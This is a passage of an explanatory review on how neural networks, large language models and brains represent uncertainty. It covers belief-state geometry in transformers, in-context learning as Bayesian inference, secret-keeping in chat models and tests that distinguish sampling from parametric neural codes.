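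The formula doesn't extend to every process. The post *constrained belief updates and geometric structures* applies it to RRXOR, where only combinations of earlier bits, and no single one, give information about the current bit. The formula then predicts that attention to earlier bits contributes nothing, but a trained four-layer transformer still predicted the sequences well. Its attention declined with distance, as in Mess3, but in the last layer instead of the first.

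### Separate beliefs about separate processes

The exact belief state grows quickly when several hidden processes run at once. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combines five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional state, that together determine one visible symbol out of 432. A joint belief about all five can vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information in ten dimensions.

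The trained transformer used the compact representation, with a separate belief for each process. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Each process had its own part of the residual stream, nearly at right angles to the others. This happened even in larger networks with room for the full joint belief.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are random, so each symbol is evidence about either all five processes or none of them. This makes the beliefs about the processes correlated, so five separate beliefs can no longer represent the exact posterior. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When 20% of the symbols were random, they stayed close to this format. With more noise, they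 gradually used more dimensions and predicted better.

These networks therefore began with something like the factorised approximation from variational inference. The evidence is indirect, because the 5% of variation outside the counted dimensions could still carry some information about the correlations.

### Processes that have no finite set of hidden states

For some processes, the correct belief is a short list of numbers that aren't probabilities of hidden states. These numbers are enough to predict the process perfectly, although a hidden Markov model of it would need infinitely many states. After each symbol, the observer updates the numbers with a fixed linear rule and rescales them, as in the ordinary filter. Some of these models use the mathematics of quantum systems and others need a more general version of it, so researchers call them quantum and post-quantum. Ordinary computers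 can run both kinds, because the numbers are real numbers that a network's activations can represent.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on Mess3, one quantum process and one post-quantum process. In every trained network, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs, each a list of numbers, from the activations, while untrained networks gave a poor fit. In transformers and LSTMs, the angles between the recovered beliefs matched the exact ones almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99). For the two non-classical processes, the angles matched those from a classical model that uses only the last three symbols much less closely (R² of 0.36 to 0.56). This comparison rules out only that classical approximation.

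The LSTMs succeeded here but failed the HMM task in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison. This may be because each network here learned a single process over its whole training run, while in the HMM task the network had to infer the probabilities of a new process from each sequence.

The experiments also suggest that training leads networks to keep whatever information helps predict future symbols, which may differ from the posterior over the variables a researcher has in mind. Many different hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. If a hidden variable affected only the first few symbols, keeping a belief about it afterwards would not reduce the network's loss.

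### Does longer training lead to the exact posterior?

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The gap between the networks' forecasts and the best possible ones shrank during training, as did the error in recovering the exact beliefs with a linear map. Both followed roughly a power law, so each fell by a similar factor with every tenfold increase in training.

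In one network trained for 100 million steps, the error in recovering the beliefs stopped falling, rose again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts notes that a transformer of finite size can't express the exact posterior, so training may be converging on a slightly different representation. The activations could pass close to the exact beliefs on the way and then move away, which would explain why the error fell and then rose. A simple mathematical model of this idea predicted the levelling off before it appeared, but it didn't fit the size of the errors. The study also shows only that better beliefs and better predictions are correlated, not that one causes the other.

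### What small processes can and cannot show

Small processes allow a precise test because their exact posteriors can be computed. In such tests, ordinary training has produced networks whose outputs closely match the posterior predictive and whose activations contain nearly the whole belief state. Training on next-symbol prediction therefore doesn't force a network to reduce its evidence to a single best guess.

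It is less clear whether the networks use these belief states. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations would change the forecasts accordingly, or whether the networks compute one belief from another.

As with the meta-trained agents, the training data act as the network's prior. Simplex, a research organisation that studies belief states in neural networks, gives the example of a network trained on tosses from 29 coins, with probabilities of heads from 1/30 to 29/30, and then tested on the fair coin. Its first forecast of heads is 50%, but after one head the exact posterior favours the coins biased towards heads, and the forecast rises to 66%. The average loss on the fair coin rises from 1 bit to 1.07 bits before further tosses bring it back down. Trained networks followed this pattern. Their forecasts are correct given a uniform prior over the 29 coins, but a network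 trained only on fair coins would predict the fair coin better.

Size is the other main limit. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and has to predict text that depends on a vast number of hidden variables. A full belief over all their combinations would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a large model would have to compress it. It could do this by keeping a separate belief about each variable, but it would lose some correlations. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for ordinary text, so researchers would need other ways to check what such a model represents. One approach is to add a known hidden variable to realistic text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) did this and found that the trained model's activations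 contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief.

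## What do large language models hold about hidden variables?

Researchers can test a large language model by giving it a small problem whose exact posterior they know and comparing its forecasts with those calculated from the posterior. The model's weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so anything it learns about the problem must be in its activations.

### In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

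Language models can learn from examples in a prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Given "3 → 6" and then "5 →", a model might continue with 10 or with 8, because doubling and adding three both fit the example. After a second example, "4 → 8", only doubling fits.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the hidden variable in in-context learning is the task. A training document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a network that predicts its later words well has to infer this shared "concept" from the earlier words. It can infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt in the same way. Its forecast is then a posterior predictive, averaged over the possible tasks. Suppose doubling and adding three are equally likely beforehand. If the first example maps 3 to 6, both tasks fit,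 and the forecast for 5 gives 10 and 8 a probability of one half each. After a second example that fits only doubling, it gives 10 a probability of one.

Xie and colleagues built a small synthetic dataset on which both transformers and LSTMs learned from examples in the prompt. Larger networks learned better from the examples, even when their training loss was no lower. The networks' answers also depended on the order of the examples. This fits the proposal less well, because an observer who knew that the order carried no information would ignore it.

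### Does imagined data change the forecast?

Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as with tosses of one coin. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that Bayesian forecasts of such data must have, called the martingale property. If a Bayesian observer draws the next few observations from its own forecasts, its forecast for the observation after those must, on average, equal its forecast before the draws.

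Suppose a coin has landed heads in 15 of 50 tosses. With a flat prior, the forecast for heads is 16/52, or 0.308. If the observer imagines one more toss, the forecast becomes 0.321 after a head and 0.302 after a tail. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each, is still 0.308, as the martingale property requires. A model whose average forecast drifts as it continues its own sequence is treating its own output as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination. They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model lacks the martingale property, its prediction for a patient may depend on the order in which it fills in the missing results.

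They had six models, including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, continue sequences many times, and compared the results with those of a standard Bayesian model.

| Data | Observed | Generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Most models within the Bayesian range, GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve | 100 | 50 | Clear departures by every model except GPT-3.5 |
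| Symptoms and diagnoses in words | 80 | 40 | Departures by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

Long continuations can fail simply because they give a model more chances to make an error. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, 63% of 100-step continuations contain at least one. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. They also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse on the coin tosses than the largest GPT-3 because they were trained to follow instructions.

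The continuations can also reveal uncertainty that a single forecast does not. A model could forecast 0.5 for heads because it puts nearly all its probability on a fair coin or because it spreads its probability evenly over all possible biases. Every long continuation has about half heads in the first case, while in the second some have mostly heads and others mostly tails. For a Bayesian model, the share of heads in a very long continuation is a sample from the posterior over the coin's bias, so the spread of these shares should shrink at a known rate as the model is given more real tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had been given few tosses. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the right rate.

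### What sensitivity to order costs

These results rule out exact Bayesian prediction by the models tested, but they don't show how far from exact the forecasts are. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measure the gap in bits of extra log loss in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They prove that, for data whose order doesn't matter, the average loss from using a single order is the error that remains after averaging the model's forecasts over all orders, plus the loss added by not averaging.

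For example, suppose the exact forecast is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.8 in the other. Averaging the two forecasts gives exactly 0.7. A user who instead picks an order at random loses 0.036 bits on average relative to the exact forecast, and averaging would remove all of this loss.

Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5, an openly available model, 256 symbols from a random source and compared its forecast of the next symbol with the exact forecast. With two possible symbols, the gap, measured by KL divergence, was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. With four symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Averaging over orderings of the symbols reduced the smaller model's two-symbol gap to 0.002 bits, though they measured this with the KL divergence in the other direction.

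They also asked whether a point estimate would explain the forecasts equally well. After four heads in four tosses, the observed frequency gives heads a probability of 1, while their Bayesian reference gives 0.9. After four symbols, the averaged forecasts of the 7-billion-parameter model were closer to the Bayesian reference than to the observed frequency, by 0.13 bits for a two-symbol alphabet and 0.76 bits for a four-symbol alphabet. By 256 symbols the two references nearly coincide, so long sequences could not have distinguished them. In linear regression, the model's forecasts also widened for inputs where the data provide little information, which a forecast using only the best-fitting line does not do.

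Most of the sensitivity to order came from the numbers that encode each word's position in a transformer. Restarting these numbers within each example reduced the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, but made the forecasts slightly worse, by 0.029 bits. Order had no effect on small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without position numbers.

The order of the evidence can still matter on other tasks, even though the gaps on symbol sequences were small. When the prompt contained 3 to 60 passages of evidence for a factual question, averaging over orders reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. A user who asks once gets a forecast from a single order, which may differ from the average.

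### Memorised tasks and general rules

Whether a forecast is Bayesian also depends on the prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained small transformers from scratch on a fixed set of tasks, such as predicting draws from one of a set of urns. They compared the networks with two exact Bayesian predictors with different priors. The memorising predictor's prior covers only the urns in the training set, while the generalising predictor's prior covers every urn that the same random process could have produced.

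Suppose the training set has two coins, which land heads 20% and 90% of the time, and a new sequence has five heads in ten tosses. The memorising predictor assigns 95% posterior probability to the 20% coin and forecasts heads with probability 0.24. The generalising predictor, which has a flat prior over biases, forecasts heads with probability 0.5.

In the account by Wurgaft and colleagues, a trained network's forecast is a weighted average of the two. The weights are the posterior probabilities that training has given to each predictor, so with 25% on memorising, the network would forecast 0.43. They model the log odds in favour of memorising as

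γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The penalty dominates early in training, so the network generalises first. If the training set has only moderately many tasks, the first term later overtakes the penalty and the network switches to memorising. The formula also implies that the switch comes disproportionately later as the number of tasks grows, and the networks followed this pattern.

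With three adjustable numbers for each kind of task, including α and γ, the model reproduced the networks' forecasts throughout training (R² of 0.97 for regression, rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns). This is a demanding test because the model has to predict when a network's behaviour changes, which a loose claim that the network is Bayesian under some prior would not do. But the networks were small, and the test covered only sequences like those in training. A pretrained language model may have learned many more than two strategies.

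### Hidden Markov models in a prompt

The hidden variable in a coin or urn problem stays the same throughout the sequence, but in a hidden Markov model (HMM) it changes, so a good forecast needs an updated belief state. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 openly available models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 HMMs, each with four hidden states and two, four or eight symbols. The language models had not been trained on these processes, but as the sequences got longer, their forecasts generally approached those of the exact filter, which uses the true probabilities.

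None of the algorithms that Dai and colleagues tried matched the models in every case. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear map recovered the exact belief state from the activations. For a three-state process, the recovered beliefs formed a noisy version of the fractal that Shai and colleagues found in their small transformers.

They then tested whether the model uses this information. While the model read one sequence, they replaced its activations at one layer and position with those from a sequence that implied a different belief, and checked whether the forecast changed to match. In an HMM whose state changes slowly and whose symbols are noisy, the first few layers already contained the belief, but replacing all the activations there had little effect on the forecast. In later layers, replacing only the part that the linear map reads changed the forecast.

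The same method showed which approximate algorithm best describes the computation. A rule that uses only the last symbol was easy to decode in this HMM, but changing the corresponding activations had almost no effect. Among the approximations, a rule that combines the last four symbols, with weights learned from the sequence so far, had the strongest effect. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models use such short windows even where earlier evidence would improve the forecast. The comparison probably favours the window rule somewhat, because the quantity decoded for it is already a list of scores for the next symbol. Changing those scores is close to changing the forecast directly, while a belief about hidden states must still be converted into a forecast.

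A belief that can be decoded from a model may have no effect on its forecasts. In OLMo-2-1B, another model in the study, a linear map accurately recovered the exact belief, but even fully replacing the activations did not steer the forecasts, which were also worse than they could have been.

### Searching for belief states in ordinary text

For ordinary text, researchers don't know which hidden variables to look for. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for simplexes, the shapes that beliefs should form. Probabilities over three states fill a triangle, and probabilities over four states fill a tetrahedron.

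The search used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped the 16,384 features into clusters that write to similar parts of the residual stream and tested whether each cluster's activity filled a simplex. Thirteen clusters passed. As a control, Levinson also formed random clusters of the same sizes, and only three of those passed.

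A cluster can look like a triangle without representing a mixture of states, because three features that respond to three different kinds of text would also produce corners. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's position within the simplex predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster did. Five of the 13 real clusters passed near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both places. None of the three random clusters passed in the reported results, although one caption says that one did.

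Three controls are too few for a firm conclusion. If passing had nothing to do with whether a cluster was real, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real clusters about 29% of the time. The screening result, 13 real clusters against three controls, is better evidence that the model's features have structure of this kind. But a simplex shape alone doesn't show that the structure is a belief.

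The most promising cluster seems to encode whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Pushing the activations towards one of its corners changed the generated text in the expected direction with a score of 0.42, the highest of any cluster. However, the random clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, which overlaps with the scores of most real clusters. Inside the triangle, where the activations would represent uncertainty about the person, position predicted the next word worse than a single feature did. Another cluster predicted the next word well both near the corners and in the interior, but Levinson could not find a clear meaning for its corners.

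#### A planted variable

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* avoids the problem of the unknown variable by adding a known one. While Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, a program pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. The experimenter could calculate Gemma's word probabilities for every direction, and from those the exact posterior over the direction. A new transformer with 110 million weights then learned from the text alone.

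Two control models had the same design. One learned from text with no pushes, and the other from text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven.

| Model | R² of a linear map to the exact belief | Finds the active direction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Trained on jumps to any direction | 0.41 | 52% |
| Trained on text without pushes | Low | Above chance |
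| Exact observer | | 76.2% |

Most of the 0.49 therefore doesn't depend on knowing how the hidden variable moves. Each word carries some evidence about the current direction, so a model can infer it from the last few sentences. Only the remaining 0.08 comes from knowing the ring, which helps mainly after a change. Before the first change in each document, the ring model and the jump model did equally well, as expected, because there was no earlier direction to use.

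The average activations for the eight directions distinguished the ring model from the controls more clearly. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order fitted best for the ring model but ranked in the middle for both controls. However, the ring was not the main pattern in the activations, and the experiment did not test whether changing the belief would change the model's predictions.

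### One text out of many

A language model usually generates text by sampling one word at a time. The finished text is therefore a single sample from many possible texts, and it may not show how uncertain the model was. If a model gives Tuesday a probability of 0.4, Wednesday 0.35 and Thursday 0.25, the text may read "The meeting is on Tuesday" without mentioning the other two days.

If a user asks an assistant to think of a number and the assistant answers that it has one, there may be no number. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains why. In a standard chat, the system feeds the whole conversation back into the model at every turn. It may store some intermediate results to save time, but these depend only on the words so far and the fixed weights. Chance enters only when the program draws words, so the system keeps no record of a random choice between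 3 and 7 that never appeared as words.

The model could still commit to a number without writing it down if a fixed rule always produced the same one, say 7, from the same opening. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that would detect this. The test asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, asks whether the number is 1, 2 and so on up to 10. If the model has a number in every conversation, the ten probabilities of "yes" must add up to one, whether the number is always 7 or varies at random. Most of the 17 models answered "no" too often for the total to reach one, and their "yes" answers clustered at 7. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters came closer to a total of one than the versions with 70 and 405 billion.

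A total of one would not prove that the model had chosen a number, because a model that answers "yes" to each number 10% of the time without having chosen one would also pass. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) has a similar limit. In its version of twenty questions, the model is supposed to pick a secret word from a list and loses as soon as an answer contradicts its earlier ones, so it could win by staying consistent without ever picking a word. Murray Shanahan and colleagues had earlier drawn a wider conclusion from the same game. They argued that a dialogue agent plays a "superposition" of the many possible characters that fit its replies so far, rather than a single character with a settled secret.

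#### A host with no secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag show how well a host without a secret number can do in Bulls and Cows. Normally, the host picks one of the 27,216 possible numbers with five different digits, and the other player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

In a number-guessing game, a host can play without choosing a secret number. At each guess, it draws a random number from those that fit all its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number, and then discards it. This is equivalent to drawing a new sample from the exact posterior over the secret at every turn. Its games have exactly the same distribution as those of an honest host, which picks one number at the start and keeps it, so a player can't tell the two apart from the results. In simulations, both took an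 average of 5.92 guesses.

A less careful host soon contradicts itself. If it ignores its earlier answers, 79% of games contain a contradiction by the fifth turn. Even if it follows them on 95% of turns, 12% of games do. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. It contradicted itself in every game, for the first time between the fourth and seventh turns. It once rejected the only number consistent with its earlier answers.

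According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) gives a general proof that an agent with access only to the public conversation cannot both leave open what its secret is and stay consistent with one fixed secret. Agents with a private memory reached up to 100% consistency in Hangman. Some newer systems keep a model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, which could serve the same purpose if the model writes the secret there.

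### Reasoning in words and in vectors

Written reasoning also follows a single path. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to a method that leads to the answer 12, and 0.3 each to two other methods that both lead to 15. The total probability of 15 is then 0.6. A model that writes out the most likely method answers 12. A model that samples a method according to these probabilities answers 12 in 40% of runs. Taking a majority vote over five such runs gives 15 about 68% of the time, just as more samples helped the corridor robot.

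Choosing a method in writing is less final than keeping a single best guess in memory. The point tracker in the corridor lost its earlier evidence, but a language model still has the original question in its prompt, so it can go back and try another method. It can also write down several possibilities with their probabilities. However, each later word is conditioned on the method already written, and a model that never writes a word like "alternatively" may never try the others.

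A model can also reason without choosing words at every step. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to feed its last vector of activations back in as the next input. Such a vector could represent all three methods with their weights, as the small networks trained on HMMs represent whole belief states, and later steps could then add up the probabilities for 15. The model did better than one that reasoned in writing on a puzzle that required searching a graph, but worse on school arithmetic.

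When Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through, it assigned probability to several possible next steps. This does not establish that the vectors carry several paths, because an ordinary model also spreads probability over several next words before one is drawn. An experiment would have to show that the alternatives survive over several steps and affect the final answer. A person also cannot read reasoning done in vectors.

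### Training a model to state its confidence

Researchers can train a model to estimate how likely it is to be right, instead of inferring its uncertainty from its activations or its texts. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten openly available models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. Before answering a multiple-choice question on science, medicine or arithmetic, each model estimated the probability that it would choose the correct option. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics that were not in the training questions. Part of the gain may come from a change of method, since the models stated the first estimates in words, while a linear probe read the later ones from the activations.

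Yax and colleagues then compared trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's answers and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 90% to a wrong option out of four and splits the rest equally. Its accuracy is 0.03 but its consistency is 0.69.

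The trained confidence followed accuracy more closely when questions were similar to the training data, and consistency more closely when they were less similar. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic questions and tested on a closely related kind of arithmetic, its confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions and tested on a different medical topic, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. Its confidence was high on many medical questions that it reliably got wrong. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the questions were about science or medicine.

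Consistency appeared early in training and transferred to new subjects, while accuracy came later and did not transfer. When the researchers moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, confidence still followed consistency but mostly stopped following accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models get consistency from their own internal state but learn accuracy from which kinds of question they get right. A model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the concentration of its answers does not distinguish the two.

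Similarly, a corridor robot that assumes too low an error rate for its sensor cannot discover the mistake from its own ten probabilities.

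## Can one tell which representation a system uses?

The corridor robot cannot detect from its own ten probabilities that its assumed error rate is wrong, and a researcher studying the robot from outside has a related problem. To predict what the robot will do, the researcher has to assume both a representation and a generative model. If the prediction fails, either assumption could be wrong.

A correct prediction can also fit more than one representation. After one "door" reading, the robot that kept only its MAP estimate entered without reading the sign. A robot with an exact posterior would do the same if its prior gave cell 2 a probability of 0.18 and cell 8 only 0.02. Its posterior would be 0.60 for cell 2 and 0.067 for cell 8, so entering would be worth 4.67 and reading the sign first would be worth 4.0. Raising the penalty at cell 8 from 20 to more than 30 would distinguish the two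 robots, because the exact one would read the sign first and the MAP one would still enter. This test works only if the robot's prior stays the same when the penalty changes.

### Samples of orientation or samples of features

Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond more strongly as contrast rises, but their tuning curves keep the same shape. Whether this counts against sampling depends on what the hidden variable is.

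Suppose first that the neurons sample the orientation itself, and that the posterior has a standard deviation of 20° at low contrast and 10° at high contrast. Raising the contrast then doubles the probability density at the true orientation and cuts the density 30° away to about a fifteenth. Neurons that prefer orientations 30° away should almost stop firing, but in recordings they fire more.

Now suppose the neurons sample the intensities of local image features, as in the one-feature model described earlier, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. At contrast c, the average sample is 4c²/(1 + 4c²) times the feature's true intensity, so raising the contrast from 0.5 to 1 raises this factor from 0.5 to 0.8. The average response then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for a neuron whose feature matches the pattern perfectly, and from 0.2 to 0.32 for one whose feature matches only 40% as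 well. Both responses increase by 60%, so the tuning curve keeps its shape.

The recordings therefore count against sampling of orientation, but not against sampling in general. A distributed distributional code for orientation has the same problem, since its tuning curves should also narrow as certainty grows. Haefner and colleagues think that choosing a different hidden variable might solve the problem for this code too, but nobody has studied this in detail.

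A researcher can also attribute the same beliefs to either an approximation or a different generative model. The factorised bell curve for the robot and the trolley, which gave each position a variance of 0.19 and no correlation, is also the exact posterior of an observer who believes that two separate instruments measured the positions. To tell these apart, the researcher could measure the distance between the robot and the trolley more accurately, so that the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The factorised approximation's variance for each position would then fall to 0.02, but the observer who believes in separate instruments would have no reason to become more confident.

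### Samples that also serve as parameters

Sampling and parametric codes are not always rivals. Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples*, proved that the same activity can fit both descriptions. In their model, an image is a sum of features, each multiplied by its intensity, plus noise. V1 activity consists of samples of the intensities. An experimenter shows pictures T(s) that depend only on an orientation s, with pixel noise of variance σ², and asks what the neurons' average activity x̄ implies about s. After many samples the answer is

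p(s | x̄) ∝ g(s) exp(h(s) · x̄), where h(s) = T(s)ᵀA / σ²

Each column of A is one neuron's feature, and g(s) accounts for the experimenter's prior and the strength of the picture. The log probability of each orientation is therefore a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, which defines a probabilistic population code. A neuron's weight for an orientation is the overlap between its feature and the picture, divided by the noise variance.

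For example, suppose the orientation is either vertical or horizontal. One neuron's feature has an overlap of 1 with the vertical picture and 0 with the horizontal one, and a second neuron's feature has the reverse. If σ² is 0.25 and the neurons' average activities are 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, the log odds in favour of vertical are (0.6 − 0.2)/0.25 = 1.6, or odds of about five to one.

This calculation doesn't use the neurons' variation over time, so the odds are the same whether the first neuron's activity is always 0.6 or alternates between 0.2 and 1.0. The variation represents uncertainty about the feature's intensity, while the uncertainty about orientation comes from the pixel noise. Adding noise to make the orientation harder to see therefore won't necessarily make the neurons more variable. If the features are either present or absent, a neuron's firing rate is proportional to the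 probability that its feature is present and linearly related to the log probability of each orientation.

The equivalence is exact only for infinitely many samples, and Shivkumar and colleagues don't claim that their image model is a particularly good account of V1. Unlike the original version, their population code needs different weights at different contrasts. If the contrast doubles in the example and the average activities double with it, the weights double too, and the correct odds become about 600 to one. A later brain area that kept the old weights would calculate odds of only 25 to one. The weights also depend on the pictures, so the later area would have to learn one set for striped patterns and another for rotated pictures of houses.

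### Encoding and decoding

The result depends on two uses of Bayes' rule. *Bayesian encoding and decoding as distinct perspectives on neural coding* (Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. In Bayesian encoding, the brain has an internal model with its own hidden variables, and the question is how neural circuits carry out inference in that model. In Bayesian decoding, the question is how circuits could recover information about the world, such as a pattern's orientation, from sensory activity. In the example above, the neurons encode a posterior over feature intensities by sampling, and an observer can decode a posterior over orientation from them.

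As a neuron produces more samples, the posterior over feature intensities that it encodes stays equally wide, because the extra samples only describe it more accurately. But the posterior over orientation that an observer can decode becomes narrower. In simulations by Shivkumar and colleagues, the decoded posterior was wide and varied from run to run when there were few samples, then settled on one narrow curve as the number of samples grew.

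"V1 uses a population code for orientation" and "V1 samples image features" can both be true. A researcher can also decode posteriors over spatial frequency or any other property of a picture by choosing different weights, so successful decoding does not show which variable the brain infers.

Some tests avoid this problem because they don't require researchers to know the hidden variable. Haefner and colleagues describe one, from work by Gábor Lengyel and colleagues, that compares responses to different stimuli. Suppose the posterior for stimulus C is an equal mixture of the posteriors for A and B. If a neuron's average rate is 10 for A and 2 for B, a sampling code and a distributed distributional code both predict 6 for C. A probabilistic population code generally doesn't, because its activity relates to the logarithm of probability. The test can therefore distinguish the population code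 from the other two, but not those two from each other.

### The same bias from two kinds of approximation

Behaviour can mislead researchers in a similar way. In a common experiment, a person sees a series of noisy pictures and decides which of two categories they came from. The best strategy is to give equally informative pictures equal weight. In 2016 Ralf Haefner, Pietro Berkes and József Fiser showed that a model in which the brain represents uncertainty with samples gives too much weight to the early pictures.

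The bias comes from feedback. The brain's current belief about the category acts as a prior when the brain interprets the next picture. To use that interpretation as fresh evidence, the brain has to remove the influence of the prior. An approximate method may remove only part of it, in which case the rest is counted twice. If each step adds an extra 10% of the existing log odds, the first of ten pictures gets 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, times the weight of the last.

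In 2021 Richard Lange and colleagues derived the same bias, overweighting early evidence, from variational inference, with parameters instead of samples. The bias therefore supports approximate inference of this general kind but doesn't favour either representation. Similarly, the sensitivity of language models to the order of examples rules out exact inference but doesn't show which approximation they use. Lange and colleagues also explained behaviour in two related tasks with the same generative model structure and inference algorithm. Haefner and colleagues recommend this kind of check because a researcher who can choose a new generative model for each task can explain almost anything.

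### What a person's estimates reveal

*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) works out how much a researcher can learn from estimates alone, such as a person's reports of the orientation of a line. Its model observer has a prior, an encoding that is more precise for some values than for others, and a loss function equal to the error raised to a power p. The observer reports the posterior median if p is 1 and the posterior mean if p is 2.

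If the sensory noise is small and the same on every trial, the estimates reveal the encoding but not the prior and the loss function separately. An observer with prior π₁ and power p₁ behaves the same as one with power p₂ and prior

π₂(θ) ∝ π₁(θ) J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

where J(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the observer senses the value θ. For an observer who reports the MAP estimate, the formula uses −1 for p. Suppose J is four times as large for vertical lines as for diagonal ones. An observer who reports the posterior mean and has a flat prior gives the same answers as one who reports the MAP estimate and thinks vertical lines are only 35% as likely as diagonal ones.

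Collecting estimates at several noise levels usually removes this ambiguity, because different combinations of prior and loss function predict different changes in the average error as noise grows. In data from an experiment that showed tilted patterns for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds, the best and worst loss functions typically differed by less than 5 units of log likelihood when all 2,000 trials used a single duration. The gap could exceed 20 when the same number of trials was split between two very different durations. Across all 9,936 trials, the best-fitting loss functions raised the error to a high power, such as 8, which punishes large errors far more than squared error does.

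The prior and loss function sometimes remain confounded however many noise levels are tested. This happens with judgments of time intervals, where people's errors grow in proportion to the interval's length, if their prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Hahn and colleagues suggest changing the prior by first getting people used to a different range of intervals, for example one in which two lengths are common.

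This method can distinguish people who report a posterior mean from those who report a MAP estimate. It doesn't show how they represent the posterior, because exact probabilities, a suitable bell curve or a large set of samples could all produce the same mean.

### Transfer to new payoffs

A driver may slow down in the dark because distances are hard to judge, or because of a learned rule about darkness. Lippl and colleagues propose two criteria for deciding whether a system represents uncertainty as a probability distribution. The first is source invariance. If darkness and fog make another car's distance equally uncertain, the representation of that uncertainty should be the same in both. If one can still tell from the neurons whether it is dark or foggy, their activity at least partly represents the cause. The representation should also be specific to distance, so it should not change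 when only the car's colour becomes harder to see.

Source invariance doesn't rule out a heuristic, such as "rely more on past experience when unsure", so the second criterion is probabilistic transfer. The subject learns a new payoff while almost certain about the hidden variable, then faces it for the first time while uncertain. A subject that applies probability theory can respond correctly without further learning. For a payoff of x², where x has mean μ and variance σ², the expected payoff is μ² + σ². If the mean is 4, the expected payoff is 16 when the subject is certain and 25 when the standard deviation is 3. A subject that has only learned a rule for cases where x is known has no reason to arrive at 25.

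The payoff determines which representations this test can tell apart. The table shows two payoffs that the corridor robot could learn while it knows which cell it is in and then evaluate after one "door" reading.

| What the robot keeps | Squared distance from cell 1 | 10 points beside a door |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 21.8 | 6.7 |
| Mean and standard deviation, used as a bell curve | 21.8 | 1.8 |
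| Ten samples | 21.8 on average, standard deviation 7.8 | 6.7 on average, standard deviation 1.5 |
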